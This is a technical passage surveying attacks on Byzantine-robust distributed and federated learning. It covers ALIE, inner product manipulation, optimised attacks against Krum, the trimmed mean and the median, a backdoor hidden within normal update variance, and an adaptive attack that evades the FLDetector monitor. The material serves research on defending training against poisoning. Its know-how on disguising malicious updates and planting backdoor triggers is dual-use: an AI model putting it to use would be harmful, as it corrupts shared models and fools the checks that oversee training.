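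If data poisoning is both more realistic and weaker, defending against arbitrary messages may be wasted effort. The 2022 paper by Farhadkhani and colleagues disputes this. They prove that, under certain conditions, an attacker who can only choose data can do as much as one who can choose gradients. The proof concerns personalised learning, in which each user $i$ has a model $\theta_i$ of their own and all of them share a model $w$. Training minimises

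$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[L_i(\theta_i)+\lambda\lVert w-\theta_i\rVert^2\Big],$$

where $L_i$ is the loss on user $i$'s data and the second term keeps the personal models near the shared one. In each round, user $i$ sends the gradient of the second term with respect to $w$, which is $2\lambda(w-\theta_i)$.

Suppose that an attacker sends false gradients that settle down to a vector $g$ and bring the shared model to a target $w^*$. A user whose personal model was fixed at

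$$\theta^*=w^*-\frac{g}{2\lambda}$$

would send exactly $g$ at that point, so the attacker can replace the false gradients with this one false model. It then has to make the training algorithm produce $\theta^*$ from data. To do so, it takes a large number of inputs and labels them as $\theta^*$ would. An algorithm that learns each user's preferences correctly will learn $\theta^*$, and the shared model will end up as close to $w^*$ as the attacker likes.

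The theorem requires convex losses, a constant learning rate and false gradients that converge. This last condition excludes attackers that keep changing their behaviour. The theorem also requires that any user with enough data recovers their own preferred model, whatever the others supply. Farhadkhani and colleagues prove that linear and logistic regression meet this requirement. Deep networks generally do not, because swapping two neurons changes the parameters but not what the network computes, so there is no single preferred model. The theory still covers a network in which only the last layer is trained.

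The attack also worked in practice on MNIST with a linear classifier, where one attacker with 2,000 fabricated images overruled ten users with 60,000 honest ones and shifted every label by one. Some pixel values in the fabricated images lay outside the normal range, and a version with valid values needed many more images. The attack on gradients failed when the penalty in the formula was the distance $\lambda\lVert w-\theta_i\rVert$ instead of its square, because without the square no user can pull on the shared model with a force greater than $\lambda$, however extreme their own model is. The geometric median differs from the average for the same reason.

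Farhadkhani and colleagues present the theorem as an answer to Shejwalkar and colleagues, and conclude that the threat from arbitrary gradients is "not unrealistic". The two positions conflict less than this suggests. In the personalised scheme, a user sends $2\lambda(w-\theta_i)$, which can be any vector if $\theta_i$ is far enough away. In ordinary federated learning, a user sends the gradient of a loss on data, so the limits illustrated by the $\max$ example still apply. The two groups also have different systems in mind. Farhadkhani and colleagues consider recommendation algorithms on social media, and mention the billions of fake accounts that Facebook removed in 2019, whereas Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that fake accounts are under control.

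A later paper makes the case without personalised models. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning*, do not try to convert one kind of attack into the other. They compare the best result that a training method can guarantee against each. Let $\zeta^2$ measure how much the honest workers' gradients differ because of their data, and let $\mu$ measure how steeply the loss rises away from its minimum. If $f$ workers have poisoned data, no method of the usual kind can guarantee a final loss closer to the minimum than the order of

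$$\frac{f}{n}\cdot\frac{\zeta^2}{\mu}.$$

The proof uses two situations that the server cannot tell apart. In both, most workers hold data at one point and $f$ workers hold data at another point far away. The server should ignore the $f$ workers if they are poisoned, but take them into account if they are an honest minority. Whatever it does will be wrong in one of the two situations, even though the attacker uses only false data.

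Trimmed-mean aggregation with momentum achieves an error of the same order even if the $f$ workers may send anything. The final error of a server that defends against arbitrary messages is therefore at most a constant factor larger than that of a server that defends only against poisoned data. The proven training speeds match only when the loss curves about equally in all directions. Otherwise, the guarantee against arbitrary messages is slower by a factor that the authors suspect is unavoidable.

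The loss must also be smooth and satisfy the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, $\lVert\nabla Q\rVert^2\ge 2\mu\,(Q-Q_{\min})$, where $Q$ is the average loss of the honest workers. This condition allows some non-convex losses, but it rules out any point where the gradient vanishes above the minimum. The comparison covers only the training loss, and a 2025 analysis of how well models generalise to new data does find a difference between the two threats. The result is also about the worst possible data. Swapping $l$ for $9-l$ is only one way to poison a dataset, so a scheme that withstands it may still fail against more carefully chosen data.

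## Attacks that hide within the normal variation of honest updates

Honest workers send different updates even when their data come from the same distribution, because each computes its gradient on a different random batch. An aggregation rule has to tolerate this variation, or it would discard honest updates. An attacker can exploit that tolerance by sending updates that are wrong but no more unusual than the honest ones. Three papers from 2018 and 2019 showed how much harm such updates can do, and researchers still use two of the attacks from these papers as standard tests.

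### One wrong entry among a million

Krum and similar rules score an update by its distance from the others. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2018) pointed out in *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* that a distance does not show whether two vectors differ slightly in every entry or enormously in one. Honest updates differ slightly in every entry, and over a million entries these differences add up to a large distance. An attacker can put all of that distance into a single entry.

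The adversarial workers in their attack send the mean of the honest updates with an extra amount $\gamma$ added to one entry. To see how large $\gamma$ can be, suppose that each of the $d$ entries of an honest update varies independently with standard deviation $\sigma$. The squared distance between two honest updates is then about $2d\sigma^2$, and the squared distance from an honest update to the mean is about $d\sigma^2$. The adversarial vector is no further from the honest updates than they are from one another as long as

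$$d\sigma^2+\gamma^2\le 2d\sigma^2,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad \gamma\le\sigma\sqrt d .$$

The rule that El Mhamdi and colleagues call Brute, known in later papers as minimum-diameter averaging (MDA), averages the $n-f$ updates that lie closest together. Under this rule, the attacker can move one entry by 1,000 standard deviations when the model has a million parameters.

Krum leaves even more room if the adversarial workers all send the same vector. With $n=2f+3$, each score counts $f+1$ neighbours. For an adversarial vector, $f-1$ of these are its own copies at distance zero and only two are honest, so its score is about $2(d\sigma^2+\gamma^2)$. An honest update scores about $2(f+1)d\sigma^2$. Krum therefore selects the adversarial vector whenever

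$$\gamma\le\sigma\sqrt{fd}.$$

In one experiment, 27 of 57 workers were adversarial and the model had about 80,000 parameters, which gives a leeway of roughly 1,470 standard deviations. Measuring distance by only the largest difference in any entry stops the leeway from growing with $d$, but it does not remove the problem, because the attacker can still alter every entry at once.

The experiment with 57 workers used MNIST digits, and the attack lasted only the first 50 rounds. Neither Krum nor the medoid (the update with the smallest total distance to the others) recovered in the next 950. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, 18 of 39 workers attacked throughout. Krum's final accuracy was 33% lower, and the medoid produced no useful model. Brute kept its accuracy in both tests, but with only 11 workers, because it has to compare too many subsets to handle more. Its workers also used larger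 batches, which make $\sigma$ smaller. When El Mhamdi and colleagues raised the initial learning rate on CIFAR-10 from 0.1 to 0.5, Brute failed as well.

These failures are consistent with the proofs that training with such rules converges. The proofs guarantee only that the model approaches a point where the gradient is zero. A neural network's loss has many such points, and at some of them the model is useless. One large error can push the model into a region from which ordinary training leads only to one of these bad points.

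### Bulyan

To close the gap, El Mhamdi and colleagues proposed Bulyan, which adds a check on each entry to an existing rule such as Krum. The server first runs Krum, sets the chosen update aside, and repeats on the rest until it has selected $n-2f$ updates. Then, for each entry, it takes the median of the selected values and averages the $n-4f$ values closest to it. Bulyan requires $n\ge 4f+3$, so just under a quarter of the workers can be adversarial.

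The second stage discards $2f$ values per entry. At most $f$ of these are adversarial, so at least $f$ are honest. Each remaining value is therefore no further from the median than some honest value. The median lies within the honest range because most of the selected updates are honest. This reduces how far the attacker can shift any one entry from the order of $\sigma\sqrt d$ to the order of $\sigma$.

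When 9 of 39 workers were adversarial, Bulyan did as well on both datasets as averaging only the honest updates. Krum and the medoid failed on MNIST at an initial learning rate of 1. They withstood the attack at 0.2, but training became needlessly slow.

Bulyan limits the error in each entry, but not the number of entries that contain an error. An update that is off by $\sigma$ in each of its $d$ entries lies $\sigma\sqrt d$ from the mean, as far away as an update with a single error of $\sigma\sqrt d$.

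### A Little Is Enough

Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, built an attack on small errors in every entry. The attack is usually known as ALIE. Let $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j$ be the mean and standard deviation of entry $j$ across the honest updates. Every adversarial worker sends the vector $b$ with

$$b_j=\mu_j+z\,\sigma_j .$$

With identically distributed data, the attacker does not need to be omniscient, because it can estimate $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j$ from its own workers' data. The shift's direction is unrelated to the gradient, but the shift does harm because it has the same sign in every round, whereas honest workers' errors vary in sign and partly cancel. Over $T$ rounds, random errors of size $\sigma_j$ add up to about $\sigma_j\sqrt T$, but a constant shift of $z\sigma_j$ adds up to $z\sigma_jT$ unless the gradient pulls the model back.

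The strength $z$ should be as large as possible without making $b_j$ an outlier. Baruch and colleagues chose it so that the adversarial value becomes the median. For that, the $f$ adversarial workers need enough honest workers beyond them to form a majority, namely

$$s=\left\lfloor \tfrac n2+1\right\rfloor-f .$$

If honest values follow a normal distribution with cumulative distribution function $\Phi$, a fraction $1-\Phi(z)$ of them lies more than $z$ standard deviations above the mean. Baruch and colleagues take the largest $z$ for which $\Phi(z)<(n-s)/n$. With $n=50$ workers, $f=24$ of them malicious, the attacker needs $s=26-24=2$ honest workers beyond its value. Then $(n-s)/n=48/50=0.96$, and a normal table gives $z=1.75$.

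This calculation divides by all 50 workers, although only the 26 honest ones can lie beyond the adversarial value. On average, only about one of the 26 exceeds 1.75 standard deviations. A NeurIPS review of *A Little Is Enough* (2019) gives the condition with honest workers only, as $\Phi(z)\le(n-f-s)/(n-f)$, which makes the fraction $24/26$ and $z$ about 1.43. The mistake weakens the attack only slightly, because even with too few honest workers beyond the adversarial value, the median still falls on or next to the highest honest values.

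The choice of formula for the attack strength $z$ matters when comparing experiments. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (2020) uses the version with honest workers and reports $z\approx1.06$ for 25 workers, 11 of them adversarial, where the original formula gives 1.41. *Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2020) reports a strength of about 1.5 for 50 workers, 24 of them adversarial. Two papers that report results "under ALIE" may have used attacks of quite different strength.

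Baruch and colleagues did not follow the formula in their experiments either. They trained with 51 workers, of which 12 were adversarial on MNIST and about 20% on CIFAR-10. For 12 adversaries among 51 workers, the formula gives $z\approx0.6$, but they used 1.5 on MNIST and 1 on CIFAR-10. Their CIFAR-10 network reached 59.6% accuracy before the attack.

| Aggregation rule | Relative fall in accuracy | Accuracy that remains |
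|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 28% | about 43% |
| Trimmed mean | 45% | about 33% |
| Bulyan | 52% | about 29% |
| Krum | 66% | about 20% |

The falls must be relative to clean accuracy, since an accuracy of 59.6% cannot drop by 66 percentage points. Another of their experiments supports this reading. They shifted the updates of all 51 workers by one standard deviation and averaged them, and accuracy fell to 20.9%. Krum gave nearly the same result, as it should if it selects the adversarial vector in most rounds.

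Krum is likely to select that vector because at $z=1$ its squared distance to an honest update is about $(1+z^2)\,d\sigma^2=2d\sigma^2$, the same as between two honest updates, and its copies are at distance zero from it. When Krum selects it, the model receives the full shift of one standard deviation in every entry.

The plain average did best because it dilutes the shift. Ten adversarial workers among 51 move each entry of the average by only about $0.2\sigma$. The version of the trimmed mean that Baruch and colleagues used keeps the $n-2f$ values nearest the median. If the honest values are normally distributed, the 31 values it keeps include all ten adversarial ones, and the result moves by about $0.5\sigma$. The discarded values are honest, and most lie on the side away from the attack, so they would have pulled the result back. Bulyan concentrates the attack further because Krum picks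 the adversarial updates in the first stage, so they can make up ten of the 31 selected updates instead of ten of the original 51.

Averaging is still unsafe, because one worker that sends a long enough vector controls the average completely. Baruch and colleagues suggest having one adversarial worker use that older attack and the rest use ALIE, so that the attacker doesn't need to know whether the server uses a robust rule.

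An attacker can also use this variation to hide a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a chosen pattern in the input triggers. The attacker trains a model to label every image with a bright square in one corner as 0, and clips each parameter to within $z$ standard deviations of the mean. On MNIST, with $z=0.2$, Krum, Bulyan and the trimmed mean all produced models that mislabelled at least 99.9% of the marked images, while accuracy on normal images fell by less than one percentage point. With plain averaging, the model mislabelled 36.9% of the marked images, and 100% in another run with a stronger shift and more weight on the backdoor. An experimenter who measured only ordinary accuracy would have seen almost nothing wrong in either run.

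The conference reviewers accepted the central idea but questioned how widely it applied. Baruch and colleagues claimed to overcome all existing defences, but one reviewer noted that they had not tested DRACO, which has several workers compute the same gradients so that the server does not depend on robust statistics. The reviewer also thought that testing on small datasets with a single set-up of workers was not enough to validate an attack. According to the abstract of the published *A Little Is Enough*, the main condition for the attack is that the variance between the workers' gradients is high enough. The attack did more damage on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST because workers' gradients differ more on a harder task, which makes a shift of one standard deviation larger relative to the gradient.

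### Inner product manipulation

Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019), in *Fall of Empires*, attacked the direction of the aggregated update. For a small step, the change in the loss $Q$ is approximately

$$Q(w-\eta F)-Q(w)\approx-\eta\,\langle\nabla Q(w),F\rangle ,$$

where $\langle\cdot,\cdot\rangle$ is the inner product, which is positive if two vectors point in broadly the same direction and negative if they point in broadly opposite ones. The loss falls only if the inner product of the true gradient and the aggregated update $F$ is positive. Most proofs for robust rules limit the distance between the two vectors instead. Near a minimum the gradient becomes very short, and a vector within the permitted distance can then point the opposite way.

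In inner product manipulation (IPM), every adversarial worker sends

$$-\frac{\varepsilon}{n-f}\sum_{i\ \text{honest}}v_i .$$

This attack flips the sign of the honest mean, with $\varepsilon$ in place of $\tau$. Xie and colleagues showed that the damage depends on matching $\varepsilon$ to the aggregation rule, and that the most damaging value for one rule may be harmless to another.

Their theorem on the coordinate-wise median covers the largest minority of attackers, $n=2f+1$. Let $g$ be the expected honest gradient, and let every entry of an honest update have a standard deviation of at least $\sigma$. If

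$$\max_j|g_j|<\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n-f-1}} ,$$

then the attackers can choose vectors for which the inner product of $g$ and the expected median is negative. For an entry with $g_j>0$, they send $f$ values below all the honest ones. The median of the $2f+1$ values is then the smallest honest value. Xie and colleagues argue that this lies on average at least $\sigma/\sqrt{n-f-1}$ below $g_j$, so it is negative when the condition holds. As training converges, $g$ approaches zero but the noise from random batches remains, so the condition eventually holds.

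In one example, three honest workers send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, which have a mean of 0.1. Two adversarial workers send −4 and −2. The median of all five values is −0.1, which came from an honest worker but has the opposite sign to the honest mean.

The theorem needs an extra assumption, because it fails for skewed noise. Suppose an honest value is 1 with a probability of 5% and otherwise 0. Its mean is 0.05 and its standard deviation is about 0.22, which meets the theorem's condition for 13 honest workers and 12 adversarial ones (0.05 < 0.063). But no honest value is negative, so the attackers cannot make the median negative. With normally distributed noise, the smallest of 13 honest values lies on average $1.67\sigma$ below the mean, so the attackers can reverse the sign of entries up to that size, while the theorem covers only entries below $0.29\sigma$.

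Krum requires the opposite choice of $\varepsilon$. The adversarial vector lies $(1+\varepsilon)\lVert\bar v\rVert$ from the honest mean $\bar v$. By the same reasoning as for a single wrong entry, Krum selects it at $n=2f+3$ if

$$(1+\varepsilon)\lVert\bar v\rVert\le\sigma\sqrt{fd} .$$

A small $\varepsilon$ keeps the vector within this leeway, and because Krum outputs a single update, the server then steps in exactly the wrong direction. If $\varepsilon$ is too large, the vector is an obvious outlier. Xie and colleagues proved a version of this that does not assume normal noise but requires more than 20 honest workers at $\varepsilon=1$ and more than 884 at $\varepsilon=0.1$.

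In practice, far fewer workers were enough. Xie and colleagues trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with 25 workers and started the attack after the model had made some progress. With 11 adversarial workers, the attack succeeded against Krum at $\varepsilon$ = 0.1, 0.5 and 1 but failed at 10. With 12 adversarial workers, it succeeded against the median at 0.1 and 10. The model stopped improving at $\varepsilon=0$, and the median worked at −10, where the adversarial vectors point in the right direction.

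The example with three honest values shows the same pattern for the median. If the two adversarial workers send $-\varepsilon$ times the honest mean of 0.1, the median is 0.3 at $\varepsilon=-10$, 0 at $\varepsilon=0$, −0.05 at $\varepsilon=0.5$, and −0.1 at any $\varepsilon$ of 1 or more. A larger $\varepsilon$ strengthens the reversal until the adversarial values lie beyond all the honest ones, and then the median stops changing. Increasing $\varepsilon$ further doesn't weaken the attack, so large values are the attackers' safest choice against the median.

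In these experiments, the attacker controlled nearly half the workers, the most that either rule can tolerate. The results show that the rules can fail within their stated limits, but not how well they would work if only 5% of workers were adversarial.

### How one attack can rank defences in the wrong order

Xie and colleagues give a second example, with six honest values (0, 0.02, 0.14, 0.26, 0.38 and 0.5) and three adversarial values of −0.1. The honest mean is about 0.22, so this is IPM with $\varepsilon\approx0.46$. The table adds results for the same honest values at $\varepsilon=10$, where the adversarial workers send −2.17.

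| Aggregation rule | Result at ε ≈ 0.46 | Result at ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.11 | −0.58 |
| Median | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Krum | −0.10 | 0.14 |

At the smaller attack strength, the plain average comes closest to the honest mean, and Krum does worst, with an output of the wrong sign. At the larger strength the ranking is reversed, so an experimenter who tested only one strength would recommend the rule that does worst at the other.

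According to Xie and colleagues, something similar happened in the original experiments on these rules. Blanchard and colleagues tested Krum against the reversed gradient "scaled to a large length", which Krum easily excludes. Yin and colleagues tested the median against flipped labels, which probably produce values on both sides of the honest ones, so their effects on the median partly cancel. Both rules passed these tests but later failed against an attack that the original threat model allows.

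Bulyan's results are just as uneven. It was the best rule in the 2018 tests, where the attack put its whole error into one entry of the update. In the 2019 tests, where the attack spread the error over all entries, it did worse than the trimmed mean and the plain average. A ranking under one attack mostly shows which rules withstand that attack. To compare defences, an experimenter has to run each rule against several attacks, including one that exploits its weakness, and compare the rules' worst results.

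### How researchers use the two attacks now

The accuracy figures in the original papers are of historical interest only. The CIFAR-10 network that Baruch and colleagues used reached 59.6% without any attack, whereas the networks in *Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent* reached 91.7% a year later. The harm from a shift of one standard deviation depends on the model, the batch size and the use of momentum, so the drops in accuracy reported in the original papers are a poor guide to other set-ups.

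ALIE and IPM have become standard tests. *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (Guerraoui, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) ran both against the aggregation rules Krum, MDA, the median and Bulyan, with 3 or 6 adversarial workers among 15. The honest workers added random noise to their updates to protect the privacy of their data, which also gives an attacker more variation to hide in. ALIE did more damage than IPM. MDA did best under IPM with six attackers and strong privacy noise, while Bulyan did best under ALIE with three attackers and less noise. Under IPM with three attackers and less noise, all the rules did about equally well. In the harder settings, the workers needed batches of at least 1,000 to match the accuracy that training without attackers reached with batches of about 50. Larger batches reduce the variation between honest updates, which leaves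 an attacker less room to hide.

More recent papers follow the same practice. *Reconciling Communication Compression and Byzantine-Robustness in Distributed Learning* (2025) tests two attacks, ALIE and IPM, and computes ALIE's standard deviations from the honest workers' momentum vectors. Other papers set the attack strength $z$ by hand. *A Mirror Descent-Based Algorithm for Corruption-Tolerant Distributed Gradient Descent* (2024) uses $z=1.5$ with 30% of workers adversarial, where the original formula would give at most about 0.84. In that test, the trimmed mean and Krum lost much of their accuracy on MNIST early in training. *FedSECA* (2024) reports that the formula's $z$ was ineffective in a small federation of organisations, and instead uses a value just above 1, chosen by its effect on undefended training.

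Choosing $z$ this way ensures that the attack does harm when there is no defence, but a different strength may do far more damage against a particular robust rule. *Aggressive or Imperceptible, or Both* (2024) points out that ALIE and IPM in their original form keep the same strength throughout training, while later attacks tune it automatically. ALIE and IPM also need recalibrating when the honest workers hold different kinds of data. In experiments by Guerraoui and colleagues, training often reached reasonable accuracy even when the conditions of their theory did not hold. They suspected that the attacks they used were "arguably sub-optimal" and called for stronger ones.

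## Attacks optimised against the rule under test

ALIE and IPM fix the form of the adversarial vector and leave its strength to a formula or to the experimenter, although the most damaging strength depends on the aggregation rule. An attacker who knows the rule can do better by trying out candidate vectors on a copy of it before sending anything. If the attacker also knows the honest updates, its task in each round is to solve

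$$\max_{b_1,\dots,b_f}\ \lVert F(v_1,\dots,v_{n-f},\,b_1,\dots,b_f)-\bar v\rVert ,$$

where $\bar v$ is the mean of the honest updates and $b_1,\dots,b_f$ are the vectors that the adversarial workers send. Under plain averaging there is no maximum, whereas a robust rule keeps it finite.

Finding the exact maximum is usually impractical. With 20 adversarial workers and a million parameters, the attacker would have to choose 20 million numbers. Krum's output also jumps from one update to another as the candidates change, so small adjustments often don't show how to improve the attack. Most published attacks therefore reduce the problem to a single unknown. The attacker picks a direction by a simple recipe, searches only for how far to go in that direction, and has all adversarial workers send the same vector or nearly the same one.

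### A fixed direction

Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, used the signs of the honest update as the direction. Let $u$ be the aggregate that the server would compute if all $n$ workers were honest, and let $s$ be the vector of its signs, with an entry of 1 where $u$ is positive and −1 where it is negative. The attacker maximises

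$$s^{\top}\big(u-F(v_1,\dots,v_{n-f},b_1,\dots,b_f)\big).$$

This adds up, over all entries, how far the attack moves the aggregate against the direction it would have taken without the attack. Movement in that direction counts as negative.

Against Krum, the adversarial workers send $b=-\lambda s$, and the attacker looks for the largest $\lambda$ at which Krum still selects $b$. The search needs a starting point above the answer. Only $n-2f-1$ of the neighbours in the score of $b$ are honest, since the rest are its own copies. Let $S$ be the lowest score of any honest update, counting only honest neighbours. For $b$ to win, at least one honest update must lie within $\sqrt{S/(n-2f-1)}$ of it. The length of $b$ is $\lambda\sqrt d$, so

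$$\lambda\sqrt d\ \le\ \max_i\lVert v_i\rVert+\sqrt{\frac{S}{n-2f-1}} .$$

The attacker starts at this limit and halves $\lambda$ until Krum selects $b$, giving up if $\lambda$ falls below 0.00001. Fang and colleagues call this a binary search, but it stops at the first value that works, which may be little more than half the largest value that works. The other $f-1$ workers then send random vectors very close to $b$, since a server could easily spot identical copies.

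Attacking the trimmed mean or the median requires no search. Where the honest aggregate would increase an entry, the adversarial workers send values below every honest one, and where it would decrease the entry, they send values above every honest one. Fang and colleagues state that this maximises their objective exactly. The distance beyond the honest range makes no difference, so the workers keep their values close to that range to avoid attention.

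A rough calculation shows how far adversarial workers can shift each rule's output. Suppose that 20 of 100 workers are adversarial and that honest entries vary normally with standard deviation $\sigma$. The trimmed mean drops the 20 adversarial values and the 20 honest values at the opposite end, which shifts the entry by about $0.4\sigma$. The median shifts by about $0.3\sigma$. Krum selects an adversarial vector that lies up to about $1.3\sigma$ from the honest mean in every entry.

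The error rates of logistic regression on MNIST digits follow the same order. Fang and colleagues used 100 workers, 20 of them adversarial, with moderately heterogeneous data, and averaged the results over 50 runs.

| Attack | Krum | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14% | 12% | 13% |
| Gaussian | 13% | 11% | 13% |
| Label flipping | 13% | 13% | 15% |
| Optimised, attacker sees only its own workers | 72% | 23% | 19% |
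| Optimised, attacker sees everything | 80% | 52% | 29% |

When a neural network replaced logistic regression, the median had a higher error than the trimmed mean (32% against 23%), so the calculation does not predict every result. The Gaussian attack in this table is very weak by design. It draws each entry from a normal distribution fitted to the workers' genuine updates, so its vectors look much like genuine ones and have no consistent direction.

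An attacker that sees only its own workers has to estimate the signs from what those workers would honestly have sent. On the neural network with the trimmed mean, it got 76% of the signs right with 100 workers and 72% with 50. It also has to guess where the honest range ends, so it sends values three to four standard deviations from the mean. If the honest values are normally distributed, a value three standard deviations out lies beyond all 80 of them with a probability of about 90%.

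Fang and colleagues also tested attackers who assumed the wrong rule. The attack designed for Krum raised the error of the trimmed mean only from 12% to 15%, and that of the median from 13% to 18%. The attack designed for the trimmed mean raised the median's error to 20% but had no effect on Krum. The lack of effect on Krum is expected, because a vector that is off by three standard deviations in every entry is much further from the honest updates than they are from one another. The attack on Krum raised the error of Bulyan, which uses Krum in its first stage, from 14% to 38%.

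Even a thoroughly optimised attack can have little effect if it was optimised against the wrong target. Fang and colleagues used an existing method to optimise poisoned training data against ordinary, centralised training. The method took ten days on a graphics card to produce 240 poisoned images, which raised the error of a centrally trained model from 10% to 16%. When the attacker spread the images over its workers, the error under Krum, the trimmed mean and the median rose by at most two percentage points.

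### The largest perturbation that passes

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, in *Manipulating the Byzantine* (2021), proposed a general framework for attacks that start from the honest mean instead of from zero. The adversarial workers send

$$b=\bar v+\gamma p ,$$

and the attacker looks for the largest $\gamma$ that gets past the rule. As Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey and benchmark of attacks and defences, describe it, the direction $p$ can be the reversed honest mean scaled to length 1, its reversed signs, or the negative standard deviation of each entry. The last of these is ALIE's direction with the sign changed. An experimenter can try all three and keep the most damaging.

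If the attacker does not know the rule, it needs a substitute for "gets past". Min-Max requires that $b$ be no further from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other:

$$\max_i\lVert b-v_i\rVert\ \le\ \max_{i,j}\lVert v_i-v_j\rVert .$$

Min-Sum limits the sum of squared distances instead. The sum for $b$ may be no larger than the largest sum for any honest update:

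$$\sum_i\lVert b-v_i\rVert^2\ \le\ \max_j\sum_i\lVert v_j-v_i\rVert^2 .$$

The Min-Sum formula in *SoK* sums over all pairs of honest updates on its right-hand side, which contradicts the description next to it. With 80 honest workers, the formula would let the attacker send vectors several times as far from the honest mean as the description allows.

With many parameters and identically distributed data, the Min-Max and Min-Sum conditions allow nearly the same perturbation. When $p$ has length 1, both give $\gamma\approx\sigma\sqrt d$, the same leeway as for the single wrong entry described earlier. If the attacker spreads the perturbation evenly, each entry shifts by about one standard deviation, which is less than the $1.3\sigma$ that an attacker who knows the rule could use against Krum. Plain averaging would let the attacker use a perturbation of any size, but Min-Max and Min-Sum still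 limit it to the spread of the honest workers.

### A grid of strengths

The ByzFL library keeps the vectors of ALIE and IPM and optimises only their strength, written $\tau$ for both. In each round, Opt-ALIE and Opt-IPM run the aggregation rule with every $\tau$ on a predefined grid and keep the one that puts the output furthest from the honest mean. Unlike Min-Max, they need no separate condition for which vectors the rule will accept, because if Krum, for example, rejects a vector, the output stays among the honest updates and the distance is small. Only the range of the grid limits $\tau$, and each value on it requires one extra aggregation.

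The six honest values from the earlier example (0, 0.02, 0.14, 0.26, 0.38 and 0.5, with a mean of about 0.22) show how the search works. Three adversarial workers use IPM, and the grid has five values.

| Strength τ | Value sent | Plain average | Median | Krum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.02 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −0.11 | 0.11 | 0.02 | −0.11 |
| 1 | −0.22 | 0.07 | 0.02 | −0.22 |
| 2 | −0.43 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
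| 10 | −2.17 | −0.58 | 0.02 | 0.14 |

The search picks a strength of 1 against Krum and 10 against the plain average. Every strength on the grid gives the same result against the median. Min-Max would stop at a value of 0 in this example and Min-Sum at about −0.07, so an attacker who can run Krum gains a lot.

Each of these searches finds the best strength for one kind of vector, and a different kind may do more damage. González and colleagues give an example with ten honest workers, two adversarial ones and highly heterogeneous data. The trimmed mean, applied after steps that shorten and mix the updates, did well under Opt-ALIE but worse under two other attacks.

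### Displacement and damage

All these attacks maximise a quantity measured within a single round, while the experimenter wants to know how bad the final model can get. Distance from the honest mean is an imperfect measure of that damage, partly because it ignores direction. If the honest mean is 1.1, outputs of 0.1 and 2.1 are equally far from it, but 2.1 makes the server take a longer step in the right direction.

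To measure how much this matters, Fang and colleagues compared their objective with one that maximises the total displacement of the entries, regardless of direction. The error rates in the same logistic regression experiment were:

| Objective | Krum | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 14% | 12% | 13% |
| Largest displacement in any direction | 87% | 10% | 12% |
| Largest displacement against the honest direction | 80% | 52% | 29% |

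The directed attack on the trimmed mean more than quadrupled the error, while the undirected attack did no harm, even though it moves the aggregate at least as far for any given set of honest updates. The undirected attack's shifts probably cancel over rounds, because in each entry it picks whichever side allows the larger shift. When honest values scatter about equally on both sides, that choice is close to random and changes from round to round. The result for Krum fits this explanation, because there the undirected attack subtracts the same $\lambda$ from every parameter in every round, so its effects add up.

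A comparison by Khan and colleagues suggests that even the directed objective is only a rough guide. They trained a classifier on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, using the trimmed mean with 20 adversarial workers among 100. With strongly heterogeneous data (Dirichlet parameter α = 0.1), accuracy was 86% without an attack, 59% under Fang and colleagues' attack (which Khan and colleagues call Stat-Opt), and 51% under Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's attack (Dyn-Opt). With less heterogeneous data (α = 0.5), accuracy under Stat-Opt was 80%.

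Khan and colleagues attribute the difference to Dyn-Opt fitting its perturbation to the data in each round, whereas Stat-Opt uses only signs. But Stat-Opt is supposed to be optimal against the trimmed mean. If Khan and colleagues' implementation follows the original, no other attack can score higher on Fang and colleagues' objective for the same honest updates. Dyn-Opt still produced a worse model. The objective gives a shift of a given size the same weight in every parameter, although some parameters affect the loss far more than others. It also covers only the current round, although the honest workers will compute new gradients in later rounds and may undo the damage.

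Maximising the final loss directly would require a complete training run to evaluate each candidate attack. The single-round objective is popular because it takes less computation. But a high displacement does not guarantee a bad model, so experimenters still have to train the model to the end and measure its accuracy.

### Adapting an attack to FLDetector

Some defences do more than aggregate, so an attacker has to get past an additional check. FLDetector looks for malicious workers by predicting what each worker will send. For worker $k$ in round $t$, the prediction is

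$$\hat v_k^{\,t}=v_k^{\,t-1}+H\,(w_t-w_{t-1}) ,$$

where $H$ is an estimate, based on recent rounds, of how gradients change when the parameters change. The server measures the distance between the prediction and the update that arrives, averages it over several rounds, and sorts the workers into clusters by this score. It then removes the cluster with the higher scores and restarts training. The idea is that honest updates follow the model in a regular way and manipulated ones do not.

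Khan and colleagues turned the formula against the defence. Their adversarial workers compute the same prediction and send

$$v_k^{\,t}=v_k^{\,t-1}+H\,(w_t-w_{t-1})+P .$$

Such an update differs from the prediction by exactly $P$. The attack sets the length of $P$ to the average gap between predicted and actual updates, so the adversarial workers' scores look ordinary. The direction of $P$ is free, and the attack takes it from the options in Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's framework. Because each prediction starts from the worker's own last update, the perturbations can accumulate. If $P$ keeps its direction, the update contains $50P$ after 50 rounds, although it differs from the server's prediction by only $P$ in each round.

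FLDetector made no mistakes on MNIST or Fashion-MNIST when Khan and colleagues added noise to the workers' images or labels, but it made many under the adaptive attack when 20% of workers were adversarial. The table shows the share of adversarial workers it missed and the share of honest workers it removed.

| Dataset | FedSGD: missed | FedSGD: wrongly removed | FedAvg: missed | FedAvg: wrongly removed |
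|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100% | 45% | 100% | 1% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30% | 62% | 100% | 6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 33% | 35% | 67% | 17% |
| FEMNIST | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

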